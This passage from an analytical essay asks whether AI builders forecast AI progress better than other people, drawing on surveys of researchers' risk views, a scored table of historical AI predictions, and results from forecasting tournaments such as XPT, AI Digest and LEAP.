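| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Academics and industry staff gave similar answers, but safety researchers' answers differed from both. The safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests there were only about seven of them. Most came from an AI safety fellowship that also funded the study. This sample is therefore a poor guide to how much safety researchers in general differ from their colleagues.

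The sample as a whole was less divided than the averages suggest. 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% thought such risks were overstated. These figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, since someone who believes the public exaggerates a danger can still want engineers to guard against it.

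Field took his statements from interviews that the researcher Vael Gates held with around 100 AI experts in March 2022, months before ChatGPT. Gates presented them with standard arguments that AI could threaten humanity and asked for their reactions. Field analysed 42 of the interviews and used the most common objections. Among his survey respondents, 42% still agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, and 35% that people could simply switch off an AI that misbehaved. Gates also found that machine learning researchers preferred to read about the risks in technical work by other machine learning researchers rather than in philosophical essays.

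### Does familiarity cause concern?

Many of Field's respondents did not know the terms safety researchers use, such as "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same subgoals. For example, a system told to cure a disease and one told to maximise profits would both do better if nobody switched them off and they had more money and computing power. Hinton's argument about harmful subgoals relies on this idea.

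Most of Field's respondents did not know much about instrumental convergence, one of the main arguments that AI is dangerous. In his detailed results, 21% knew it well or fairly well, 16% knew a little, and 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it. Field's abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share who "had heard of" it, when the share was at least 37% and probably higher.

People who knew the safety literature better were more worried on average. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15% thought people could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research rather than disagreement with it.

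By his own figures, this is at most a small part of the explanation. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23. Squared, that means differences in familiarity account for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. People can also know an idea without knowing its name. Most respondents were unfamiliar with the term, but 51% agreed that advanced AI would spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control.

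The cause could also run the other way, because someone who already fears AI has a reason to learn the vocabulary. A safety fellowship, for example, could attract worried people and then teach them the terms. Field's survey included a small experiment relevant to this question. Each respondent read one of four randomly assigned passages and then rated the statements again. Three of the passages were warnings about advanced technology, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Concern rose slightly, but Field could not show that any of the warnings had more effect than the news article.

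A few minutes of reading is a weak test, and only 87 people reached the final part of the survey. Months of study might change more minds. A better experiment would offer a long course on AI risk to randomly chosen builders and compare their views a year later with those of builders who had not taken it.

A listener can ask a builder who dismisses the danger of AI to explain the argument for it. If the builder describes instrumental convergence accurately and says why it would not apply to real systems, the listener has a technical reason to consider. A builder who has never come across the argument may still be right that AI is safe, but their confidence is not evidence against the argument.

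## Which of the builders' predictions came true, and which failed?

A listener can also look at what builders have predicted before. AI researchers have made public predictions since the field began in the 1950s, and many of the deadlines have passed. These are some of the best known, with their results as of December 2026:

| Who and when | Prediction | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCarthy, Minsky, Rochester and Shannon, 1955 | Ten scientists can make a significant advance towards thinking machines in a summer | 1956 | Failed |
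| Simon and Newell, 1958 | A computer will be world chess champion | 1968 | Failed; a computer beat the champion in 1997 |
| Simon, 1965 | Machines will be able to do any work a man can do | 1985 | Failed |
| Levy, 1968 | No program will beat him at chess | 1978 | Came true |
| Minsky, 1970 (disputed) | A machine will have an average person's general intelligence | 1973 to 1978 | Failed |
| Hinton, from the 1970s | Neural networks are the way to build AI | None | Came true, most visibly from 2012 |
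| Legg, 2011 | Human-level AI will arrive, most likely around 2025 | None | Open |
| Karpathy, 2012 | Computers are "really, really far away" from understanding a funny photograph | None | Too pessimistic |
| Hinton, 2016 | Deep learning will do better than radiologists | 2021, perhaps 2026 | Failed for 2021; hospitals still need radiologists |
| LeCun, 2022 | Text alone will never teach a model that an object on a table moves with the table | Never | Failed by 2023 |
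| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | AI could plausibly do an AI researcher's job | 2027 | Open |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI will write 90% of code | September 2025 | Failed |
| Karpathy, October 2025 | AGI is about a decade away | About 2035 | Open |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | It will have an automated research intern | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own measurements |

### Chess, thirty years late

In 1955, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon sought money for a summer workshop in the Dartmouth proposal, which gave artificial intelligence its name. They thought a carefully selected group could make "a significant advance" on at least one of several problems, such as getting machines to use language, form concepts or improve themselves. The participants came and went over the summer and made no such advance.

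Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written a program that proved theorems in logic, gave firmer dates. In 1958 they predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. In 1996 a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since the 1930s, and a year later IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Both achievements came almost 30 years after the deadline. Simon's 1965 claim that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years was much further from the truth at its deadline in 1985.

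Life magazine quoted Minsky in 1970 as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in three to eight years. Minsky said the magazine had misquoted him, so the quotation is poor evidence of what he believed, though critics of AI still repeat it.

In 1968 McCarthy bet the chess master David Levy that a program would beat him within ten years. Levy won the bet in 1978 by defeating the best program of the time, and lost to a much stronger one in 1989. Forecasters can't predict when a machine will beat people without knowing how good the people are. McCarthy understood computers better than almost anyone, but Levy knew how far the programs were from playing like a master.

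### Good bets and bad dates

Hinton began working on neural networks as a doctoral student in the 1970s and kept at it through the years when most researchers had given up on them. The ImageNet result of 2012 proved him right about the method. But his persistence is weak evidence that he expected it to succeed, because a scientist can reasonably spend a career on an idea with only a 20% chance of working.

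Hinton's best-known forecast was less accurate. In November 2016 he told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. By 2025 the Mayo Clinic employed more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016. That year Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

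Besides reading scans, radiologists advise other doctors, talk to patients and carry out procedures, and somebody has to take legal responsibility for a diagnosis. Hinton's knowledge of neural networks helped him a good deal in predicting how software would come to read scans, but very little in understanding the rest of the job. A medical student who took his advice in 2016 would have stayed out of radiology, which was short of staff.

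LeCun's record is also mixed. In 2016 he compared intelligence to a cake, with unsupervised learning, from unlabelled data, as the bulk of it and reinforcement learning as only the cherry on top. He correctly identified unsupervised learning as the main component three years before Karpathy warned his readers about unsupervised pretraining.

But he underestimated what such training could do with text. In January 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that a model trained on text would never learn what happens to an object on a table when somebody pushes the table, however powerful the model became, because no text explains it. Within about a year, language models were answering the question correctly.

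In 2023 LeCun gave a mathematical reason for thinking that language models were doomed. Suppose each token a model writes has a probability ε of taking the answer irretrievably off course. The chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

P(correct) = (1 − ε)^n

If ε is 0.1%, a 5,000-token answer has less than a 1% chance of being correct. LeCun thought nobody could fix this without a major redesign. But his argument assumes that the model can't recover from its errors. If it notices and repairs 99 of every 100, ε is effectively 0.001% and the chance rises to about 95%. Reasoning models do go back and correct themselves. A defender of LeCun could call their training a redesign, but these models still write one token at a time, which he had said would doom them.

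Karpathy made a similar mistake as a doctoral student. *The state of Computer Vision and AI* (Karpathy, 2012) discusses a photograph of President Obama pressing his foot on the scales while another man weighs himself. To understand it, a computer would have to recognise that some of the people are reflections in mirrors, know how scales work and guess what the man is thinking. Karpathy found the prospect depressing and suspected that a machine might need a body and years of experience in the world. When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, he reported that it had solved the picture, but he worried that his post might have been in its training data.

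It is hard to say he was wrong, because he gave no date and someone could call eleven years "really, really far away". His guess that a machine might need a body looks worse, since GPT-4 had none, but he had hedged that too.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, made a much more specific forecast, which he repeated at the end of 2011 after giving it in earlier years. He predicted the date of human-level AI with a log-normal distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of late dates. It peaked in 2025 and had a mean of 2028. If the curve starts when he wrote, it implies a probability of about 43% by the end of 2026 and 95% by the end of 2040. His dates look far more sensible now than they did in 2011, because AI can already do much of what researchers then thought was generations away. But nobody can yet say that he was right, and people will argue over what counts as human level.

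### Ninety per cent of the code

Dario Amodei, who worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3 before co-founding Anthropic, made a much-debated forecast on March 10, 2025. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he said he expected AI to be writing 90% of code "in three to six months" and that it might be writing essentially all of it in twelve months, but he did not say whose code he meant.

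If he meant the whole software industry, he was badly wrong. When the six months ended, ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* concluded that companies were using more AI-written code but had not seen the transformation he predicted. Reock (2026), in *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%*, reports a survey of developers at more than 500 organisations, who estimated on average that AI wrote 27.4% of the code they merged (added to a shared codebase) in the first quarter of 2026, up from 22% a quarter earlier. These are guesses, but even large errors would not bring the figure near 90%.

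Amodei's forecast was more accurate if he meant code at Anthropic. AI's share of the code written there was in the low single digits before February 2025. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* put it at about 50% seven months after the forecast, and according to Anthropic it had passed 80% by May 2026, 14 months after the forecast. Amodei correctly predicted an enormous increase, but it took more than twice as long as he expected. He was also right that programmers would still have to decide what a program should do.

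Amodei defended the failed prediction in October 2025, saying it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at several companies it worked with. When the interviewer, Marc Benioff, asked whether he meant all of Anthropic's code, Amodei said he meant many teams, "not uniformly". Journalists reported the "absolutely true" claim. Redwood Research concluded that people should not put much trust in his off-the-cuff figures, especially when he has an incentive to make progress look fast. It also noted that people often misquote his twelve-month forecast by dropping the "may".

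Redwood's author had expected the forecast to fail and tried to work out how much credit this deserved. If Amodei thought there was a 65% chance of reaching 90% within six months, he gave a 35% chance to missing it. The author claims "a little over 1 bit" of credit, where one bit means having given the miss twice the probability Amodei did, in this case 70%. A listener who had trusted the two equally should now favour the author by about two to one. But the author calculated this score afterwards, from a distribution never written down at the time, so even this modest advantage is uncertain.

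A forecast about lines of code can also come true without much else changing. If an engineer spends 30% of their time writing code and AI reduces that to nothing, the engineer works only about 1.4 times as fast (1/0.7). Redwood guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive when AI wrote 90% of their code.

Amodei has since made a bolder prediction. At Davos in January 2026, he said that AI might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of a software engineer's work from start to finish (Fortune, 2026). That period ends in January 2027. He will probably prove too optimistic again, because in the autumn OpenAI's agents succeeded only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

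### The decade of agents and the eleven-month intern

Karpathy erred in the other direction. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AGI was about ten years off and that companies were exaggerating what agents could do. "Overall, the models are not there," he said (Fortune, 2025). He explained that he had spent about 15 years watching how people's predictions turned out, that he thought the remaining problems were difficult but solvable, and that "it just feels like a decade to me" (*Karpathy on Dwarkesh Podcast*, 2025). He based the date on tacit knowledge and gave no calculation that anyone else could check.

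Three months later, he was programming mostly in English by telling agents what to write, according to The Decoder. In February 2026 he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", in a post reproduced by Willison (2026).

Karpathy's forecast has not failed. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that Karpathy meant by an agent something like an employee or intern whom a company would hire, and Karpathy has until about 2035. He was also right about the agents he was using in October, if they really didn't work before December, but he did not foresee a change that was two months away.

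Later that October, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said his company also expected to have AI that could do research at the level of an intern by September 2026, and more advanced research by March 2028. Sam Altman, the chief executive, called these internal goals and warned that OpenAI might fail completely to reach them. On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal, "according to our measurements".

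OpenAI defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A year earlier, according to *OpenAI Reveals Roadmap to 2028*, it had described one that would significantly speed up researchers' work by using huge amounts of computation. The two descriptions are compatible, but neither includes a success rate. In October, agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help. Human interns need help too, so OpenAI's verdict is defensible, though a stricter judge could have failed the same system.

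A company's forecast about its own products is partly a plan. OpenAI could give the project more people and chips if it fell behind, and OpenAI both wrote the definition and judged whether the project met it. Anthropic could raise the share of code that Claude writes by encouraging its staff to use Claude as much as possible. Such forecasts are useful evidence of what a company intends and thinks it can do, but meeting one does not show the same skill as predicting something the forecaster cannot influence.

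Builders can also change their plans before their predictions can be checked. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* reports that Altman and Pachocki have backed away from fully autonomous research by 2028 and now talk of a "tandem" of people and machines. If OpenAI has no autonomous researcher in March 2028, it may have been unable to build one or may have decided not to.

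### Aschenbrenner's straight lines

Aschenbrenner's essay of June 2024 is unusually easy to check because it contains so many numbers. Two and a half years later, his main predictions stand roughly as follows:

| Prediction | Evidence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation and the efficiency of algorithms each grow about 3.2-fold a year | Near the trend in mid-2025, with wide uncertainty | On track |
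| Investment in AI grows towards a trillion dollars | Ahead of his figures by mid-2026 | On track |
| Models outpace college graduates by 2025 or 2026 | GPT-5.4 scored about 83% on a test of professional tasks | On track |
| AI revenue reaches a yearly rate of $100 billion by mid-2026 | About $60 billion in March 2026, on the most generous count | Behind |
| Open models fall away from the frontier | Three to six months behind in mid-2026 | Wrong |
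| AI can do an AI researcher's job by 2027 | Strong at programming, still weaker at choosing problems | Open |
| The US government starts an AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | More involvement, but no such project by mid-2026 | Open |

The first row is less certain than it looks. Individual models in 2025 used between about a third and two and a half times as much computation as his trend predicted. Public evidence was consistent with algorithms improving anywhere from 1.6-fold to 6.3-fold a year, so it would have been hard for his forecast to fall outside that range. His trend implied that the largest single group of chips would contain about 300,000 by mid-2025, but the largest known training runs used 100,000 to 150,000.

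In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach credits Aschenbrenner with two further predictions. Aschenbrenner expected models to do as well as possible on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, within a generation or two, and they did. He also wrote that letting a model think for the equivalent of months, rather than minutes, would greatly increase its ability. OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 that September. Dubach thinks Aschenbrenner inferred this from research on the Go program AlphaGo. But Aschenbrenner had left OpenAI only that April, and the press had reported on its reasoning research the previous November, so he may have needed less foresight than it seems.

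He has done best where he extended a measured trend, and worst on open models, where he had to guess how competitors would behave. He assumed that American companies would keep their best methods secret and that rivals would fall behind. Instead, Chinese companies such as DeepSeek made real advances and gave their models away. His defenders reply, correctly, that the best models are still proprietary. But America's lead is only a few months, and much of his case for treating the companies' secrets as a matter of national security depends on secrecy giving America a lasting lead.

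Hinton on radiology, Amodei on the software industry and Aschenbrenner on revenue all expected the world to change faster than it did. Even when a machine can do a task, employers have to buy it, trust it and reorganise the work around it. Suppose a builder is 70% sure that the machine will be ready by some date and thinks that, if it is, there is a 40% chance that most employers will be using it by then. That builder should give the social change only a 28% chance. Aschenbrenner's forecast of investment is an exception, because investment also depends on what people decide to do, and he got it right. The early predictions do not fit the pattern either, since Simon's machines could not do the work in the first place.

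### The predictions that people remember

Counting the successes and failures in a list of famous predictions is a poor way to measure the builders' accuracy, because predictions become famous when they turn out strikingly right or absurdly wrong. Hardly anyone quotes a researcher who said in 1990 that nothing much would happen by 1995. Hinton is celebrated for backing neural networks when few others would, while most people who devoted their careers to some other unpopular method have been forgotten.

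Some researchers would seem good at predicting the future by chance alone. If 1,000 researchers each made five yes-or-no predictions by tossing a coin, about 31 (1,000/2⁵) would get all five right. Journalists would have good reason to interview those 31, but the group's next predictions would be right only about half the time.

Forecasters' memories of their own predictions are not a safe guide either. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that in 2019 people like him had predicted that within five years models would earn billions of dollars and help people write code. The scaling-law paper he co-wrote in January 2020 confirms that he saw the trend in models' errors early, but not how likely he thought it was that models would earn billions.

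Many other statements are too vague to score. Michigan Public's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (2025) quotes Mark Zuckerberg's prediction that, for one project at Meta, "maybe half the development" would be done by AI "in the next year probably". He could claim success with almost any result, because he did not say what counts as development and hedged both the amount and the date.

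Amodei's forecast about Nobel laureates is a better example of how to make a forecast. In March 2025 he said there was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" chance that AI would match them across many fields within two to four years. If that hasn't happened by 2029, it won't prove he is a bad forecaster, because he left a 20% to 30% chance of being wrong. But if he made 40 separate predictions at 75% and only 15 came true, instead of the expected 30 or so, listeners would have reason to discount the next one.

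## Have builders forecast AI better than other people?

A fair test of forecasting scores everyone who answered the same questions, not only those whose predictions became famous. Researchers have run several such tests on AI forecasts. AI specialists have usually expected faster progress than skilled generalists and have mostly been more accurate, although both groups underestimated progress. But many of these specialists did not build AI systems, so the results are weaker evidence about builders than they seem.

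### An error in a spreadsheet

For several years, the best-known comparison suggested that expertise made no difference. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed 95 predictions of when AI would match human abilities, 62 of them supposedly by experts and 33 by other people. The predicted date was 16 to 25 years ahead in 34% of the expert predictions and 39% of the others. Both sets also resembled 15 older predictions that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that there seemed to be no such thing as an expert on AI timelines.

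Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that they had apparently read the wrong column of their spreadsheet. It recorded how somebody had reached a prediction, not whether that person was an expert. The label "expert authority" seems to have covered both experts who gave no reasons and outsiders who relied on experts. Five people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, therefore appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again by what people did:

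| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other people | 13% | 50% |

The groups' predictions differ, though the data are sparse. Technical knowledge probably doesn't explain the early dates, because the other AI researchers gave them less often than futurists did. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) suggests that people who are already optimistic about AI are more likely to become experts in it. We still can't tell from the corrected figures which group was right, because many of the predicted dates have not passed.

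### The 2016 survey and its repeat

Forecasts of narrower milestones are easier to score. In 2016 Grace asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, such as folding laundry. Scott Alexander compared their answers with what had happened by 2023 in an article for Asterisk magazine that year, *Through a Glass Darkly*. Six milestones had arrived earlier than the median forecast and six were late. The researchers had correctly forecast 2023 as the year AI would write a good high school history essay. The only result outside their 90% confidence intervals was that AI still could not beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds.

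Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, mostly with different researchers, and the new forecasts were much worse. By the time Alexander scored them, nine milestones had arrived early and none on time or late. Eight of the nine were outside the 90% intervals. ChatGPT reached five milestones three months after the survey closed, but the researchers had expected them to take between four and ten years. They also expected AI to play poker well enough to win the World Series by 2027, although the judges decided that a program had already reached that level in 2019.

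Alexander suspects that many respondents chose a number of years that sounded reasonable. If someone always says "six years" about a hard but possible task, and AI masters it six years later, their first answer will look prescient but an answer given shortly before it happens will look foolish. Between the two surveys, the typical forecast date moved three years later, halfway between staying the same and staying the same number of years away. The researchers were also bad at predicting the order in which AI would master tasks, since the ones they expected first were barely more likely than the others to come first.

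One of the 2016 forecasts now looks much worse than it did when Alexander scored them. The researchers' median date for AI to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals was 2066. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859, was made with AI in November 2026. The 2022 group had said 2037, which was closer but still about a decade too late.

Grace surveyed only AI researchers, so her surveys can't show whether economists or journalists would have done any better.

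### The Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a more direct comparison in 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They made forecasts, tried to change one another's minds, and could then revise their answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the results for the 38 of the 172 questions that had known answers by mid-2025.

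Four of these questions were about AI test scores. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems, MMLU a set of multiple-choice exams up to postgraduate level, and QuALITY a reading test with long passages. The fourth question was when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

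| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

AI surprised both groups, but it surprised the superforecasters more. Likelihood ratios show how much more credit the experts deserve. If the four results were independent, a listener who had trusted the groups equally should multiply the ratios:

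(21.4/9.3) × (25/7.2) × (43.5/20.1) × (8.6/2.3) ≈ 65

The listener should then trust the experts' picture of AI progress over the superforecasters' by 65 to 1. But the results are far from independent, because all four scores rose when language models improved faster than expected. If the four results are counted as one, the ratio is only about 2.5 to 1 (24.6/9.7).

Part of the experts' advantage may have come from following the news. In July 2022, during the tournament, a Google model called Minerva raised the record on MATH from 7% to 50%. Yet in their first round of forecasts, superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the score would exceed 55% in 2024. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), the machine learning researcher Steinhardt notes that the experts may have done better simply because they heard about Minerva in time. A generalist could have learned about it from a good briefing.

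Steinhardt had made his own forecasts for MATH and MMLU in 2022, and both results fell near the middle of his ranges. He ranked himself about level with Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, followed by the tournament's AI experts and then its superforecasters. He is a builder who forecast well, but on only two questions. He also had to judge the tournament's forecasts for 2024 against newer forecasts, because the results were not yet known.

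Another possible explanation for the experts' success on the AI questions is that experts may generally expect fast progress in their own field, which makes their forecasts more accurate when the field does advance quickly. On the climate questions, experts also expected more progress than the superforecasters, but there they were further off. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50 and the actual cost was $7.50. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the actual figure was 0.01 million.

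Across all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. But the typical participant did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. Many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which suits those assumptions. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median did not beat extending the current trend.

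#### Does accuracy go with worry?

The median AI expert in the tournament gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave about 0.4%. The experts forecast AI benchmarks more accurately, but that is little reason to trust them more on extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute found that correlations between people's accuracy and their views about long-term risks were close to zero.

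Benchmark scores are also a poor guide to who is right about extinction. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes the tournament's report as finding little or no difference between the groups' forecasts for the same three benchmarks in 2030. When the organisers asked superforecasters to assume that AGI would exist by 2070, their median estimate of extinction risk rose only to 1%. So superforecasters and experts mostly disagreed about what powerful AI would do, which maths benchmarks don't measure.

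#### Who were the experts?

The superforecaster Peter McCluskey, who was more worried about AI than most, complained that he "didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning". He thought the organisers had chosen people because they had a respectable publication on a catastrophic risk. McCluskey interacted with only a small fraction of the 169 participants, so he may have missed the builders. But another participant, who disagreed with him about AI risk, had a similar impression, commenting on Astral Codex Ten that most of the people worried about AI had only a surface-level understanding of machine learning.

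Too few AI specialists answered the technical questions about spending on AI training and related matters to be reported separately, so *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* groups all the experts together. About two thirds of the experts on those questions specialised in AI or in existential risk generally. The tournament is therefore decent evidence that, in 2022, people who study AI or its dangers forecast benchmarks better than superforecasters did, but much weaker evidence about people who train models.

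### Four hundred enthusiasts forecast 2025

A survey by the website AI Digest came closer to asking builders. Its 421 respondents forecast AI progress during 2025, and the research group Epoch AI analysed the results. Some 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Respondents had chosen to take part, mostly after seeing the survey on X or in AI Digest's newsletter, and they were unusually confident that AI would advance quickly. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would turn out extremely badly.

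Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were:

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning problems (1 = human experts' level) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
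| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

These benchmark forecasts are good, except the one for Cybench. Some respondents had expected companies to withhold high scores on it, because the scores might suggest that their models could help attackers. OpenAI also raised its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which the respondents had given only a 30% chance. Many had argued that models would struggle to invent new threats, but had underestimated how much models could help people without expertise.

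The revenue forecast was only about half the actual figure. This was partly because the survey gave respondents an outdated starting point of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and even tripling $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion, which was still too low. Unlike Hinton and Amodei, who had overestimated how fast society would change, these AI enthusiasts greatly underestimated how much customers would spend.

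People who expected machines to surpass humans by 2030 forecast AI developments in 2025 about as accurately as those who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance. Epoch AI points out that someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think they are a poor measure of how close AI is to replacing people. Accurate benchmark forecasts for one year are therefore weak evidence that a forecaster's date for AGI is right.

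Nobody asked a comparison group of economists or superforecasters the same questions, so we cannot tell whether experience building AI made the builders' forecasts more accurate.

### LEAP against events

LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, compares experts' forecasts with those of superforecasters and the public. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that when experts and superforecasters disagreed in the early rounds, the experts tended to expect more progress. Both groups also tended to expect more progress than the public did.

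Some of the panel's forecasts soon proved too low. In November and December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert had predicted. The set had only 15 problems, so each was worth almost seven percentage points and luck could have made a large difference.

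By spring 2026, superforecasters had come to expect faster AI progress than the experts did on some questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey held from April 20 to May 11. One question was when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, by METR's measure. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public.

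The panel also forecast the longest tasks that AI would complete at that success rate by the end of 2026. The experts' median was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5. On May 8, before the survey had even closed, METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Getting from there to eight hours takes

log₂(8/3.1) ≈ 1.4 doublings

If the task length doubles every four months, AI would reach eight-hour tasks around October 2026. With METR's slower estimate of 196.5 days, it would do so around February 2027. Both estimates are for tasks that AI completes half the time, so they may not apply exactly at an 80% success rate. Still, someone who extended the trend would have forecast an earlier date than either group did.

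Experts and superforecasters gave similar dates for AGI. LEAP defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Assuming that most of the panel agrees before 2100 that such a system exists, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The three-year gap is small compared with the experts' uncertainty, since they gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 25% chance that it would come after 2065. But since the previous summer, superforecasters had raised their estimates of AI's effect on society by 2040 about twice as much as the experts had, which may mean that they started out too sceptical.

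#### The Riemann hypothesis

In August and September 2025, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), experts gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a prize of a million dollars. A proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, came in November 2026, which seems to answer the panel's question.

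The experts' accuracy depends on which date is scored. A common measure of error is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The 60% forecast for 2040 has an error of (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16, which is better than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would get. The 10% forecast for 2027 has an error of (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81, which is very poor. The experts were right that AI would probably do it, but most expected it to take much longer.

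Some of the low figures may have had little to do with AI. Several forecasters pointed out that the prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award, which they thought made 2027 almost impossible. Others made arguments that the proof has undermined, for example that present AI could not produce the deep new ideas such problems require. In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala had used the Riemann hypothesis to illustrate a similar point, that people can forecast progress from steady work but can hardly forecast when somebody will have an insight. If nobody knows which insights AGI still needs, its date should be even harder to predict.

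Forecasters who gave high figures often cited the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that the company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. One expert with a low forecast cited the president of the Clay Institute, which offers the prizes. In June 2025 the president had said that we were "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about the problems. The head of DeepMind had meant a different problem, about the flow of fluids, but anyone who trusted him would have been much less surprised by the proof than anyone who trusted the Clay Institute's president.

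Even so, the proof is little evidence that builders as a group forecast better or worse than other people, because computer scientists, industry staff, economists, policy specialists, superforecasters and the public had all given roughly similar forecasts. Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a median date of December 2035 in *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024). However, there were only 17 of them, and their question required AI to work independently and a journal to publish its proof.

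### The comparison nobody has made

To find out whether frontier builders forecast better than other people, someone would have to give the same questions to many of them and to academics, superforecasters and economists, then score the answers over several years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, with separate scores for machine learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. Such evidence is scarce in other fields too. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review of the research, found surprisingly few studies comparing experts with generalists. In the best of them, health professionals and forecasters did about equally well.

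Such a tournament would need a lot of questions. Suppose frontier-company staff have a squared error 0.03 lower than everyone else's on average, and the size of this advantage varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.15. The organisers could be reasonably sure that the advantage was real once it was twice its standard error:

0.03 = 2 × 0.15/√n

n = 100

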